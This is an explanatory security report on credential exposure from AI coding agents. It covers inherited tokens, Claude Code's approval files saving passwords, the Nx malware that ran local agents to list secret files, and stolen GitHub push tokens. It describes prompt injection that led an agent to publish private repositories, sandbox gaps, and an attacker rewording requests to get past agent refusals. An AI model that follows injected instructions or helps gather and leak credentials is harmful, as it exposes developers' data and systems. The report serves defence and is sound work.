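# Credential exposure from AI coding agents, and keeping push and signing credentials outside the agent's environment

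## How a coding agent comes to hold credentials, and what they are worth

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call remote services to do software work. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Devin. An agent needs a credential to download a private package, open a database or send code to a shared repository. A credential is a password, token or key that a service accepts as proof of permission. It is exposed when it ends up where someone without that permission can read or use it, such as in a public commit, in a log or on an attacker's server.

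Programmers leaked credentials long before agents existed. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, counted 23.8 million hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits made in 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) treats this figure with some caution because it is a vendor's own measurement. Agents can now leak credentials too. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) ranks coding tools from L0 (autocomplete) to L5 (an agent that starts tasks on its own). An L2 tool proposes edits and a person accepts them. At L3 the agent runs commands, tests and package installs, so a mistake can reach the developer's machine, the build server and any connected service. At L4 a person looks only at the finished result, such as a pull request (a proposal to merge a branch). The same agent may work at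 L2 for one developer and at L4 for another, depending on how each uses it.

### The credentials behind one bug fix

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a web application, run the tests and push the fix to a new branch. The model can act only by outputting tool calls, which are structured requests to open a file or execute a command. The host program carries them out and adds the results to the context, the text the model reads before producing its next step.

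Each of those steps is a request to the model provider, which bills an account for it, so the agent needs a model API key or a login before it can start. Claude Code can read the key from an environment variable, a named string that a program receives when it starts, and Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes how Claude Code sends the key as a header with its requests. If the tests depend on a private package, the package manager needs a registry token. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, usually reads this token from a configuration file in the home directory. The tests may also open a database with a password from a .env file in the project folder. Finally, git, the version-control program, uploads the branch to a host such as GitHub with an access token or an SSH key. The laptop probably also holds credentials that this job doesn't require, such as a cloud login or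 an npm token that can publish packages as well as download them.

A coding agent usually inherits whatever SSH keys, GitHub tokens, cloud profiles and npm tokens its environment contains, according to *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026). These credentials were on the machine for the developer's own use and were not issued to the agent.

A coding agent inherits the developer's access because of how operating systems work. A program that starts another program normally passes on a copy of its environment variables, and the new program runs under the same user account. File permissions depend on that account, regardless of whether a person or a model chose the command. If the developer's shell starts the agent, the agent starts the test runner, and the test runner loads a dependency, then by default the dependency's code can read the same variables and open the same files as the developer.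 Those files include saved logins, which most command-line tools keep under the home directory. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) notes that an agent on a personal laptop could leak even the key it needs for its own model provider.

Whatever a command prints enters the model's context, and the model may copy it into a source file, a commit message or a public comment. The session record also stores it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that printing an environment variable puts its value into a plaintext transcript, and that nothing enforces a written instruction to leave secrets alone.

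How often this happens by accident is less clear than how it happens. The best counts come from studies of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen and Zhang (2026) identified 520 affected skills with 1,708 security issues. They attributed 73.5% of the issues to debug logging, because agent frameworks feed printed output to the model. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a later study of a different registry, used an automated query that flagged 2,511 of nearly 49,000 skills, about 5%. Of the flagged skills, 433 had something resembling a credential near the print statement, but a check of all 433 found only 22 that printed a real secret. The rest printed things like host names, file paths or masked previews. A different matching rule picked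 out 652 more of the flagged skills, and about 11% of a sample of those were real leaks. Together, these results suggest perhaps a hundred leaking skills in the whole corpus. The same study notes that Chen and Zhang's team confirmed 352 leaks among 17,022 skills, about 2%, by executing them, which also catches secrets that appear only at run time. Accidental printing by published skills therefore looks uncommon, somewhere between a fraction of a percent and a few percent. Neither study measures how often an agent prints a secret on its own initiative while debugging a failed login.

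### Pushing a commit and signing a commit

Most of the secrets in the bug fix are bearer tokens, or behave like them. A bearer token is a secret string that gives access from any machine until it expires or someone revokes it. Under *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, possession alone is enough to use one. A service can instead tie a token to a second key that stays on the client, so that a copied token is useless. But Ganesan notes that OAuth 2.1, the current form of the main standard for delegated access, still issues plain bearer tokens by default.

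A push credential is a token or key that lets its holder write commits to a remote git repository. In a typical push over HTTPS, Git contacts the host, which requires a login. Git gets a username and token from a credential helper, a small program that stores or fetches logins, and sends them over the encrypted connection. The host looks up the token's account and accepts the commits if both the token and the account permit writing to the repository.

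SSH reaches the same result without sending a secret. The developer has placed the public half of a key pair on the account, and the client proves that it has the private half by signing data specific to that connection. Often a background program called ssh-agent (no relation to AI agents) holds the private key and returns only signatures. Signing is safer in transit, but the private key is typically stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file, and knows its passphrase if it has one, can log in from elsewhere, so Ganesan counts SSH keys among the bearer secrets. A process that can reach ssh-agent can log in without reading the key, by requesting a signature.

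Signing a commit is a separate operation that happens on the developer's machine without a server. It uses a signing key, a private key whose signatures show who vouches for a commit or release. When git creates a signed commit, it assembles a text that identifies the exact state of the files, the preceding commits, the author and the message, and passes this text to a signing program. Git then stores the signature the program returns inside the commit. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature years later, on any copy of the repository.

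The difference between a push token and a signing key matters because anyone can set the author's name in a commit to anything. A thief with only the push token can upload code under the developer's name but cannot produce a valid signature for it, which helps only if somebody checks signatures. The signing key alone lets a thief forge the developer's approval but does not give access to the repository. If a developer uses the same SSH key for both, a thief who steals that one file can push code and sign it.

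A publishing credential is a token or identity that lets its holder release a package to a public registry such as npm. The holder doesn't need to push code or sign a commit, because registries generally accept uploads from anyone authorised to publish, even if the package doesn't match the public source code.

### Three routes to harm

An agent can disclose credentials by accident, before any attacker is involved. When asked for a complete working example, it may write a real key into the source code. It may also generate logging code that records whole requests, including tokens. Jha and colleagues list both patterns and add that the usual defence, scanning repositories for secrets, covers only what someone has stored. Output that appears only briefly in a session may never be scanned.

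In theft, an attacker obtains a usable copy of the secret. Malicious code can do this without the model's help. For example, the install script of a compromised package runs under the developer's account and can read the token files. The other way is prompt injection, in which the agent reads text in a bug report, README file, web page or similar material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, attribute this weakness to the model receiving the developer's instructions and untrusted material in one stream of text, which current assistants cannot reliably separate. The resulting commands run with the developer's privileges. The separation is especially hard in software projects because, as Jha and colleagues observe, legitimate documentation is also full of instructions, such as install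 commands. A filter therefore cannot reject all text that tells the reader to do something.

Even if nobody steals a credential, an agent can use it for the wrong purpose. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The attacker never held the token. The agent had legitimate use of it, and it covered every repository the user could reach. Security researchers call this kind of misuse the confused deputy problem. It can also be hard to notice afterwards, because a service that receives the developer's token usually cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's.

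Hiding a secret from the agent helps against disclosure and theft but does nothing about misuse. The remedy for misuse is to narrow what the credential permits.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent and the code it runs can reach, which helps mainly against credential theft. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file and network limits depend on each other, because a hijacked agent could send out SSH keys without network limits, and could escape the sandbox and regain network access without file limits. It also claims that a compromised Claude Code in a sandbox cannot steal a user's SSH keys.

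The default settings give less assurance than that. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, as of June 2026, states that sandboxed commands can still read ~/.ssh and the file of Amazon cloud credentials unless the user adds those paths to a deny list. Only the network limit then keeps the key from leaving, and it has to allow the sites that the work requires, including a code host, where anyone could read a key posted in a public comment. According to documentation from October 2026, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on and covers only shell commands, while Anthropic says that local connectors and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run "with your full access". An optional setting strips variables that look like credentials from every subprocess, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* it leaves GitHub tokens in place, and those are quite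 likely to be push credentials. Keeping the credential outside the boundary is a more thorough remedy. Anthropic offers this for high-security deployments, with a proxy that adds the credential to permitted requests.

### What each credential is worth

Keeping every secret outside the agent's environment takes effort, so it helps to know which ones are worth the effort. The table rates the common ones by how far they reach, how long they last, how easily the owner can cancel them, and what damage remains after that. The ratings are judgements about typical setups, and a careful owner can improve most of them.

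| Credential | Reach | Lifetime | Ease of revocation | Damage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Everyone who trusts the key's signatures | Often years | Hard: everyone who verifies signatures has to learn of it | Forged signatures persist, and genuine ones become doubtful |
| Publishing credential | Everyone who installs the package | Minutes to years, depending on type | Easy to cancel, hard to recall a release | Malicious versions may already have run on other machines |
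| Push credential (broad token or SSH key) | Every repository the user can write to | Months to years | Easy once someone notices | Altered code, copied private source |
| Production database password | All the data in the database | Until someone changes it | Moderate: each service that uses it needs the new one | Copied data stays copied |
| Read-only registry token | The organisation's private packages | Months to years | Easy | Copied source code |
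| Model API key | One account with the model provider | Until revocation | Easy | Mostly a bill |
| Test database password | Invented data on one machine | Indefinite | Easy | Almost none |
| Session credential | What one proxy permits for one session | Minutes to hours | Expires by itself | Only what the proxy let through |

A high-value credential is one whose loss can harm people other than its owner or cause damage that revoking it does not undo. Push, publishing and signing credentials qualify, and so does the production password. A low-value credential gives narrow access, and the harm from losing it largely ends when it stops working. The clearest example is the session credential, which a system issues to one agent session and only a proxy accepts. The model API key is closer to the low end, even though it lasts a long time and a thief can run up a large bill with it. Lifetime alone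 is a poor guide to value, since the test password may never change and hardly anyone would want it.

For valuable secrets, though, how long they stay valid largely determines whether a leak becomes an intrusion. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites earlier academic work which found that many secrets in public repositories remained valid long after the commit. Deleting the file does not help much, since git keeps earlier versions and other people may have copied the repository. Chen and Zhang found that copies of skill projects undermined repairs to the originals. Revoking the credential makes the leaked copies useless, but somebody has to notice the leak first.

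### How common static keys are

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Each connector is a program called an MCP server, and most need their own login. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a research post published by the company Astrix on October 15, 2025, gives the most-quoted figures and describes the method behind them. It found that of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% require credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth, which lets a user grant a program a limited and usually short-lived token. Ganesan repeats these figures from a shorter Astrix news announcement.

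Skverer's team searched GitHub for likely repositories and had a language model classify each one from its README, without inspecting the code. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to be real servers, so the percentages probably describe some 3,600 to 3,800 servers rather than 5,205. Skverer warns that the model's judgement of whether a server uses credentials is likely to be inaccurate. The model also could not identify the type of credential mentioned by 26.4% of servers, so the figure of 53% may be too low. Among servers whose credential type it did identify, about 86% used static secrets. The search also favoured popular projects, and Astrix sells a product for the problem it measured.

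*Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, by Oliveira and Fiser for Trend Micro, another security vendor, reports that around 48% of the MCP servers reviewed recommend insecure ways to store secrets. This measure differs from the share of servers that use static keys, so the two percentages do not confirm each other exactly, but insecure credential handling is very likely common among MCP servers.

Carelessness is only part of the explanation, because the author of a connector cannot single-handedly add OAuth to a service that lacks it. MCP gained support for OAuth in March 2025, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many tools still ask users for an API key because the service they connect to does not support OAuth.

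Skverer also found that 79% of API keys reach the server through environment variables, which is also how the agent's commands inherit the developer's secrets. Astrix released a free tool with the survey that fetches the key from a vault when the server starts, so the key is no longer kept in configuration files on disk. The tool still passes the key to the server in an environment variable, and Skverer acknowledges that the tool doesn't change how much the key permits or how long the key lasts.

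## Secrets saved in Claude Code's approval files

Claude Code usually asks before it runs a shell command. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that allows the command in future. In November 2026, Apiiro, an application security company, reported that more than a thousand public GitHub repositories contained such rules with passwords and keys in them. Claude Code had saved the secrets in a file that the developers then published with the rest of their project, so no attack was needed to expose them.

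### From an approval to a public commit

*Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a typical case. A developer asks Claude Code to query a staging database, which the team uses for testing before a release. The database program needs a password, so the model takes it from the project's configuration and puts it in the command it proposes. If the developer permanently approves that command, Claude Code saves it verbatim, including the password, in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a plain text file in the project folder.

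Some approvals are harmless because the saved rule can be a pattern instead of an exact command. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows a rule that allows any command beginning with "npm test" and another that contains a complete web request with an access token in its header. The second rule is more cautious because it lets the agent repeat only that request, but it also saves the token.

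Claude Code uses a git ignore rule to try to keep the approval file on the developer's machine, where it belongs. Git reads such rules from several places, including a project's .gitignore file, which is in every copy of the repository, and a global ignore list, which belongs to one user on one computer. Menow's *Claude Code : ce clic pour gagner du temps* reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code adds the file to the global list the first time it writes the file inside a git repository.

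Apiiro found three gaps in this protection. If a developer starts work in an ordinary folder and turns it into a repository later, Claude Code may never have added the ignore rule. Copying the folder to a new laptop copies the approval file but not the ignore rule. And if anyone has already committed the file, git keeps tracking it, because ignore rules apply only to untracked files. In all three cases, the usual command for adding every changed file to a commit also adds the approval file.

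This mistake is easy to miss. A developer writing on the site ironPeak recalls that he glanced at each command for half a second before allowing it, and only later noticed that he had committed the approval file with his secrets in it.

Publishing an npm package can also expose the file, even if the developer's global git settings ignore it, because npm selects files using lists inside the project. Lakera, a security company owned by Check Point, monitored about 46,500 npm packages and found the approval file in 428 of them. According to Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained credentials, including npm tokens that can publish packages and GitHub personal access tokens.

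### What Apiiro counted

Apiiro searched public GitHub between 1 and 3 November, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). It found 104,185 copies of the approval file in 103,617 repositories. Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one secret, for a total of 1,379 distinct secrets.

iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* breaks this number down. More than a third of the secrets opened a database directly: 379 were database passwords and 122 were administrative keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. There were also 43 SSH logins for public servers, 23 Amazon cloud keys, and 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab or npm. Tokens that might let a thief push code or publish a package therefore made up only about 3% of the total. The more common danger was to data, and one file held the owner password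 for the database of a medical-records app.

Although the average is 1.1%, the rate differs widely between light and heavy users. Cornelißen reports that about one in ten files larger than 8 KB contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Longer files usually contain more saved approvals, so the risk probably grows over months of work on the same project.

Apiiro also published a wider count of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. It includes the narrow count, so the two cannot be added together. It also covers older versions of the approval file, a shared settings file that teams commit on purpose, and saved transcripts of agent sessions. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* links all 2,539 secrets to the approval prompt, but the prompt doesn't save passwords to session transcripts.

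Apiiro judged the credentials by their format and context and did not test whether they worked, though one organisation it warned confirmed that its key had been live. Infobae reports a separate count by GitGuardian that provides better evidence. It covers everything users uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, whether or not it is still online. GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials from these files, and 5,343 of them (about 17%) worked when it detected them. That is probably a minimum for how many were ever valid, since owners may have revoked some before the check and an outsider cannot test a password for a database on a private network.

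### Who committed the files

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to the study on Hacker News. He argued that Claude Code makes Git ignore the file when it creates it, so the exposed copies "were manually created and checked in". The evidence is against manual creation. GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule with the exact form that the approval prompt writes. The gaps in the ignore rule also explain how a file that Claude Code created could reach GitHub.

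It is harder to tell who committed the files. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets, a commit that changed the file named Claude as co-author. Cybernews concludes that Claude itself committed many of the files, but the data don't show that. A co-author line shows that Claude Code helped with the commit, but not whether the model or the developer chose the files, whether anyone looked at the list, or whether this commit introduced the secret. A missing co-author line doesn't prove that a person worked alone either, because users can turn the line off. Still, Claude Code helped change the file in almost half of the affected repositories, so carelessness by people working without it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

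Cherny acknowledged that Claude Code "has not done secret scrubbing" and said his team was looking into prevention, mentioning basic secret scanning and changes to auto mode as possibilities. In the meantime, he recommended using auto mode so users don't have to maintain lists of allowed commands. He replied "Yeah good catch" when a reader pointed out that the same exposure could occur in auto mode.

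When Infobae reported on 10 November, Anthropic had announced plans for a fix but not a finished one. By GitGuardian's count, monthly leaks through these files peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell 92% to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know why and refers the question to Anthropic. A complete fix cannot explain the drop, because Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in late September. Apiiro attributes the problem to Claude Code, not the model, and Cornelißen reports that only Claude Code, of the 16 coding agents compared, saved full commands this way by default. Users had been reporting the problem on GitHub since August 2025.

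### Why scanners missed many of the secrets

Cherny also advised developers to turn on the secret scanning that GitHub and other hosts offer. Apiiro's results suggest that this would catch only some of the secrets. It ran two popular open-source scanners over the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and 215 were missed by both. These counts imply that only 300 files were flagged by both, so running the two together would have caught about 81% of the files, compared with 50% for Gitleaks alone and 57% for TruffleHog alone.

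Scanners miss some secrets because they "look for key formats: a provider prefix, a long random string", according to Apiiro's report. An Amazon or GitHub token has a distinctive beginning, so it is easy to find in any file. A password that a person chose might be a pet's name followed by a year. Inside a command, it looks like an ordinary word, and only its position after the password option shows that it is a password.

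A scanner can also look for those positions, but this causes more false alarms. Only about one in 20 of the published skills that seemed to print a credential did so, and a developer who sees about 20 warnings for each real leak will soon start to ignore them.

Apiiro's figures may overstate how well the scanners perform. The comparison covers only the 1,122 files in which Apiiro itself recognised a secret, so it omits any that its method missed. It also counts a file as detected if a scanner finds one token there but misses three passwords. Scanners are further limited by where the secrets are stored. A Lakera researcher said in TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) that established tools work well on source code and version history, whereas these secrets are in an AI tool's settings, as part of approved commands.

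### Do coding agents cause more leaks?

Approval files are a small part of the wider problem of leaked secrets. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI Generated Code* cites GitGuardian's yearly report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, for which GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. The 31,088 credentials collected from approval files over 22 months equal about 0.1% of that one-year total.

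The report puts growth since 2024 at 34%, which implies about 21.4 million secrets in 2024. GitGuardian originally published a figure of 23.8 million for that year, and the rise from that figure is only 20%. The company presumably recounted 2024 using its newer methods. Secrets for AI services grew faster, by 81%, to 1,275,105. The number of people with AI keys was also growing quickly, so that increase doesn't show that agents leak keys.

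In the report's most direct comparison, 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code contained a secret, against a baseline of 1.5%. This association is real, but it could arise without Claude Code making anyone more careless. People may use the agent mostly for new applications that connect to many outside services and therefore need more keys. Newer programmers may rely on it more. Its commits may also be larger. If a typical Claude Code commit had twice as many lines as other commits, a doubled rate per commit would mean the same rate per line.

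A convincing test would follow the same developers before and after they started using the agent, or compare commits of similar size in similar projects. The 3.2% figure comes from neither kind of comparison. I would be surprised if agents had no effect, but the size of the effect is unknown.

The evidence that coding agents cause credential exposure varies by type of file. Radware's *The New .env* examined instruction files, which agents read at the start of each session, and found that a person had typed in the key in more than eight out of ten cases. In those cases, the agent had only given people a new place to leave a key. The causal link is much clearer for approval files, because Claude Code writes them itself and the password would not be there otherwise.

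### Leaks through agent skills

Secrets can also leak through agent skills. Chen and Zhang randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a snapshot they took of the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. They used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates, then ran each one with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials. Each credential carried a unique marker so that they could trace any leak to its source.

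Each candidate skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material containing a planted malicious instruction. A skill counted as suspicious if it leaked in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the runs with the planted instruction. Three reviewers then read the 1,427 suspicious skills and cleared 907, mostly because sending a credential was a declared and necessary part of the skill's function. They classed 437 as vulnerable through carelessness and 83 as malicious.

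Of the 520 skills, 394 exposed credentials through printed output, 97 exposed them through files, and 68 sent them to an attacker's server. In addition, 77 skills passed credentials in places such as command-line arguments or web addresses, where other programs and logs can record them. This weakness closely resembles the approval-file problem.

The study's claim that nearly 90% of the affected skills leak during normal execution seems too strong. By its own classification, 237 of the 437 vulnerable skills leaked at most once in three ordinary runs and counted as vulnerable because of the hostile runs. The finding that 72% of the skills with hardcoded credentials showed signs of AI-assisted development has the same weakness as GitGuardian's comparison, and is arguably weaker because it has no baseline. People who write skills for agents probably use agents to write them, so the share among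 skills without hardcoded credentials could be just as high.

### What helps once a secret is in the file

Deleting a file does not delete its copies, so Apiiro advises developers to rotate every credential the file has ever held (issue a new one and revoke the old) before they clean up the repository. Chen and Zhang found credentials in more than 50 forks (independent copies of a project) after the original projects had removed them. GitGuardian found 613 secrets from approval files in public images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, and one Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of one image. Rotation cannot undo what a thief has already done with a credential, such as copying a database.

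An ignore rule can prevent future leaks but does not undo past ones. The simplest improvement is to add the approval file to the project's own .gitignore, so that everyone who clones the repository gets the rule. If git already tracks the file, developers also have to tell git to stop tracking it. GitLab lets paying customers reject pushes by file name, but the check covers only newly added files, and a rule created for a group of projects does not apply to projects that already exist. Docker does not read .gitignore, so it needs a separate ignore file.

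Scanning during a push can stop a recognisable token before it becomes public, but it is weak at detecting typed passwords and cannot protect a file that stays on the laptop. Malware can also use secret scanners. iTnews notes that the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through npm packages in September 2025, ran one called TruffleHog over its victims' files.

It is safer to keep the secret's value out of the command. A command can refer to an environment variable by name and let the shell fill in the value from a secrets manager, so that only the name reaches the approval file. The variable has to be set beforehand, because a value typed at the front of the command is saved in the rule too. Apiiro also recommends approving patterns instead of exact commands, which keeps the password out of the file but lets the agent run more commands without asking. Neither practice stops the agent from reading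 the variable and printing it. If the agent's environment held only a placeholder instead of the real secret, the approval file would have no real secret to save.

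## Stolen push tokens: the Nx compromise and the wfx-loot campaign

In August 2025 an attacker set out to steal secrets by adding a script to Nx, an open-source tool for building and testing software that developers install about six million times a week. The script attracted attention because it used the victims' own coding agents to help with the search. The GitHub tokens it took mattered more, because they let the attacker open thousands of private repositories two days later. A larger campaign in November 2026 better shows what attackers can do with such tokens.

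### From a pull request title to a poisoned package

The attack began in Nx's CI, the automated jobs that run when code changes, where Nx added a job on 21 August to check the titles of pull requests. Strumpflohner (2025) explains for the Nx team in *S1ngularity* that the job treated a title as part of a command and ran with the repository's own permissions even when the pull request came from a stranger. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (2025), a researcher publicly pointed out the flaw that evening. Nx tried to withdraw the job the next day, but outsiders could still reach it. On 24 August the attacker used it to get a temporary token with write access to the repository, ran an altered version of Nx's release job, and copied the npm publishing token that the job held.

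The first malicious version of Nx appeared on npm at about 10:32 pm UTC on 26 August, according to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025), a report for the security company StepSecurity. Seven more followed, along with infected versions of several Nx plugins. StepSecurity estimated that the eight versions stayed online for five hours and 20 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*. Strumpflohner puts the time at four hours.

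The malicious packages lacked provenance, a signed record of which build produced a package, so Nx could tell that they had not come from its own release process. But npm also installs packages without provenance, so only people who checked for it were protected.

### What the install script took

npm runs a package's install script automatically. In this case, ordinary code collected the environment variables and the GitHub and npm tokens. If the script also found Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q on the machine, it started the agent and asked for a list of files likely to contain something valuable. The script then uploaded the files on the list.

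The script sent everything to a new public repository, which it created in the victim's account using the login saved by GitHub's command-line tool. The attacker therefore needed no server. The script encoded the data but did not encrypt it, so anyone who found the repository could read it. *s1ngularity* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that GitHub disabled the repositories at 9 am UTC on 27 August, after about eight hours of exposure.

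Wiz's later analysis, *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, reported that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked when it checked. These numbers cover only people who had installed GitHub's command-line tool and logged in to it, because the script uploaded nothing otherwise.

### How much the agents added

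StepSecurity called this the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools, and said the malware turned them into "reconnaissance and exfiltration agents". "Exfiltration" overstates the agents' role, since they only listed files and the script did the uploading. The script also ran under the same developer account as the agents, so it could have searched the same files without them.

The agents often failed to produce the list. GitGuardian counted 366 systems where the script tried to use an agent, and the agent wrote the requested file on only 95 (26%). GitGuardian suggests that many agents refused, and some explicitly declined to help collect credentials.

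Refusals explain only part of the failures. Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests and Gemini a smaller share. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini CLI could by default read only the folder it was working in. Some Claude Code installations had run out of credit, and others stopped because the user had never accepted the mode that skips permission prompts. In many other runs, the agent did as asked but searched only the Nx package's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

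The agents' file lists also led to few working secrets. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct ones in about 20,000 files that the script had uploaded after an agent listed them. GitGuardian counted over 1,100 in the whole leak. The two companies used different samples, but the agents' share was probably below a tenth, and the script may have already collected some of those secrets by itself.

Wiz mentions that using an agent gives an attacker flexibility and a better chance of avoiding detection, presumably because a request in plain English looks less suspicious to a malware scanner than code that searches for key files. An agent might also recognise a password in an unusual place that a search for known file names would miss. But the attack then depends on a working installation, a paid account and a model that complies with the request. A few weeks later, the Shai-Hulud worm used an ordinary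 secret scanner to find credentials instead.

Refusals are not reliable protection. The attacker reworded the request at least twice during the attack. Presenting the search as security testing led to more refusals, but a more patient attacker could have tested wordings in private first. The refusal rates also describe the models of August 2025 and may be quite different for current ones.

### The second wave

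On 28 August the attacker began using the stolen GitHub tokens, most of which were saved logins from GitHub's command-line tool, to rename private repositories and make them public. This requires administrative rights over a repository, so the tokens could do much more than push. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attacker also copied repositories into other compromised accounts, where the copies stayed available even if the owner made the original private again.

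Wiz counted more than 6,700 exposed repositories from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of them belonging to organisations. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories and found 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of them. Of those secrets, 11,168 worked. By GitGuardian's counts, the second wave exposed about ten times as many working secrets as the first. A developer with no other secrets on the laptop could still expose the secrets that colleagues had left in the company's private code.

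The attacker had time for this because the tokens kept working. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid on the morning of 28 August, a day after GitHub took down the repositories that displayed them. Almost 80% were still valid on the evening of the 29th. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, leaving about 5% valid. On 31 August, two compromised accounts published more than 500 further repositories from one organisation.

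Nx no longer uses a stored npm token. Its release job now authenticates to npm with a short-lived token, and a person has to approve each release. This protects Nx's npm packages but not everything else that its repositories can publish. Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that in May 2026, malware in a different set of packages stole an Nx developer's GitHub login, again from the command-line tool. The attacker could then run workflows in Nx's repository, and a malicious version of Nx Console, the project's code-editor extension, appeared on two marketplaces. A GitHub employee installed it, and the attackers then copied around 3,800 of GitHub's own private repositories.

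### What a stolen push token is worth

In November 2026, an attacker used thousands of stolen push tokens at once in a campaign that the security company Aikido named wfx-loot, after labels in the attacker's code. From 10 November, the attacker used each token to open a harmless pull request about dependency notes. This required creating a branch inside the repository, so success confirmed that the token had write access. In some of those repositories, the attacker then added a script that stole credentials.

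Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* reports Aikido's finding that 4,837 compromised accounts opened probe pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Of those pull requests, 10,431 were in repositories that the account did not own but could write to as a collaborator or organisation member. The malicious script ran in more than 1,800 repositories.

On average, each stolen account therefore gave the attacker write access to about 13 public repositories, two of which belonged to someone else. The script ran in about 3% of the repositories probed, or roughly once for every two or three accounts. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives later counts of about 1,970 runs and 66,500 probes, which is also about 3%.

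Accounts varied widely around these averages. A student's token may give access to only a few abandoned exercises, while some of the compromised accounts could push to repositories belonging to Nextcloud, the US General Services Administration or the French government's digital service. Aikido cautions that this access does not mean the script ran there.

The tens of thousands of infected repositories reported in headlines are mostly probes. The Russian-language *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026) reports that a separate search by another company, SafeDep, found malicious commits in 8,093 repositories. But SafeDep looked only at the main branches of public projects, and the script has settings for private repositories, which outside researchers cannot inspect. The attacker also reversed each change within minutes and deleted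 the logs, so the number of confirmed runs is a minimum.

Since 28 July, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them, which may partly explain why 8,093 malicious commits led to fewer than 2,000 confirmed runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* describes Gheist, a similar campaign in the autumn of 2026, in which this hold stopped every public run that Wiz examined. The hold does not cover private repositories, where the malicious workflows finished. It did not stop all of the wfx-loot runs either.

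None of the reports on wfx-loot attributes the token thefts to coding agents. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* notes that Aikido did not say how the attacker obtained the accounts. The only explanation, a partial one, comes from StepSecurity, which traced some of the tokens to the GitHub app of Fly.io, a hosting company. GitHub issues such a token when a user connects the two accounts, and anyone who holds it can act as that user. Many of the accounts had also been victims of GhostAction, an October campaign that Aikido thinks someone else probably ran. In the Gheist case, Wiz traced tokens to password-stealing malware and to earlier attacks on software packages. The wfx-loot campaign is therefore evidence of how valuable a push token is, regardless of who loses it, but it does not show how often agents lose them.

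### From push access to CI secrets and cloud accounts

Someone with a push token can usually gain access to the secrets stored in a repository's settings through its CI jobs, even though the token doesn't let them read the secrets directly. GitHub won't display a stored secret, even to the person who saved it, but it gives secrets to CI jobs that need them, for example to publish a package or update a website. The instructions for those jobs are files in the repository. Anyone who can push can usually change those files, and the next job then runs the changed instructions with access to the secrets.

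The CI system is then a confused deputy, using its access to the secrets for someone who only has permission to edit files. In wfx-loot, the attacker usually edited an existing workflow so it also ran the secret-stealing script. SafeDep found 7,309 cases of this and 771 in which the script ran when someone installed the project with npm. The npm method can also infect a developer's computer or an agent's sandbox if the developer or agent downloads the project and installs its dependencies.

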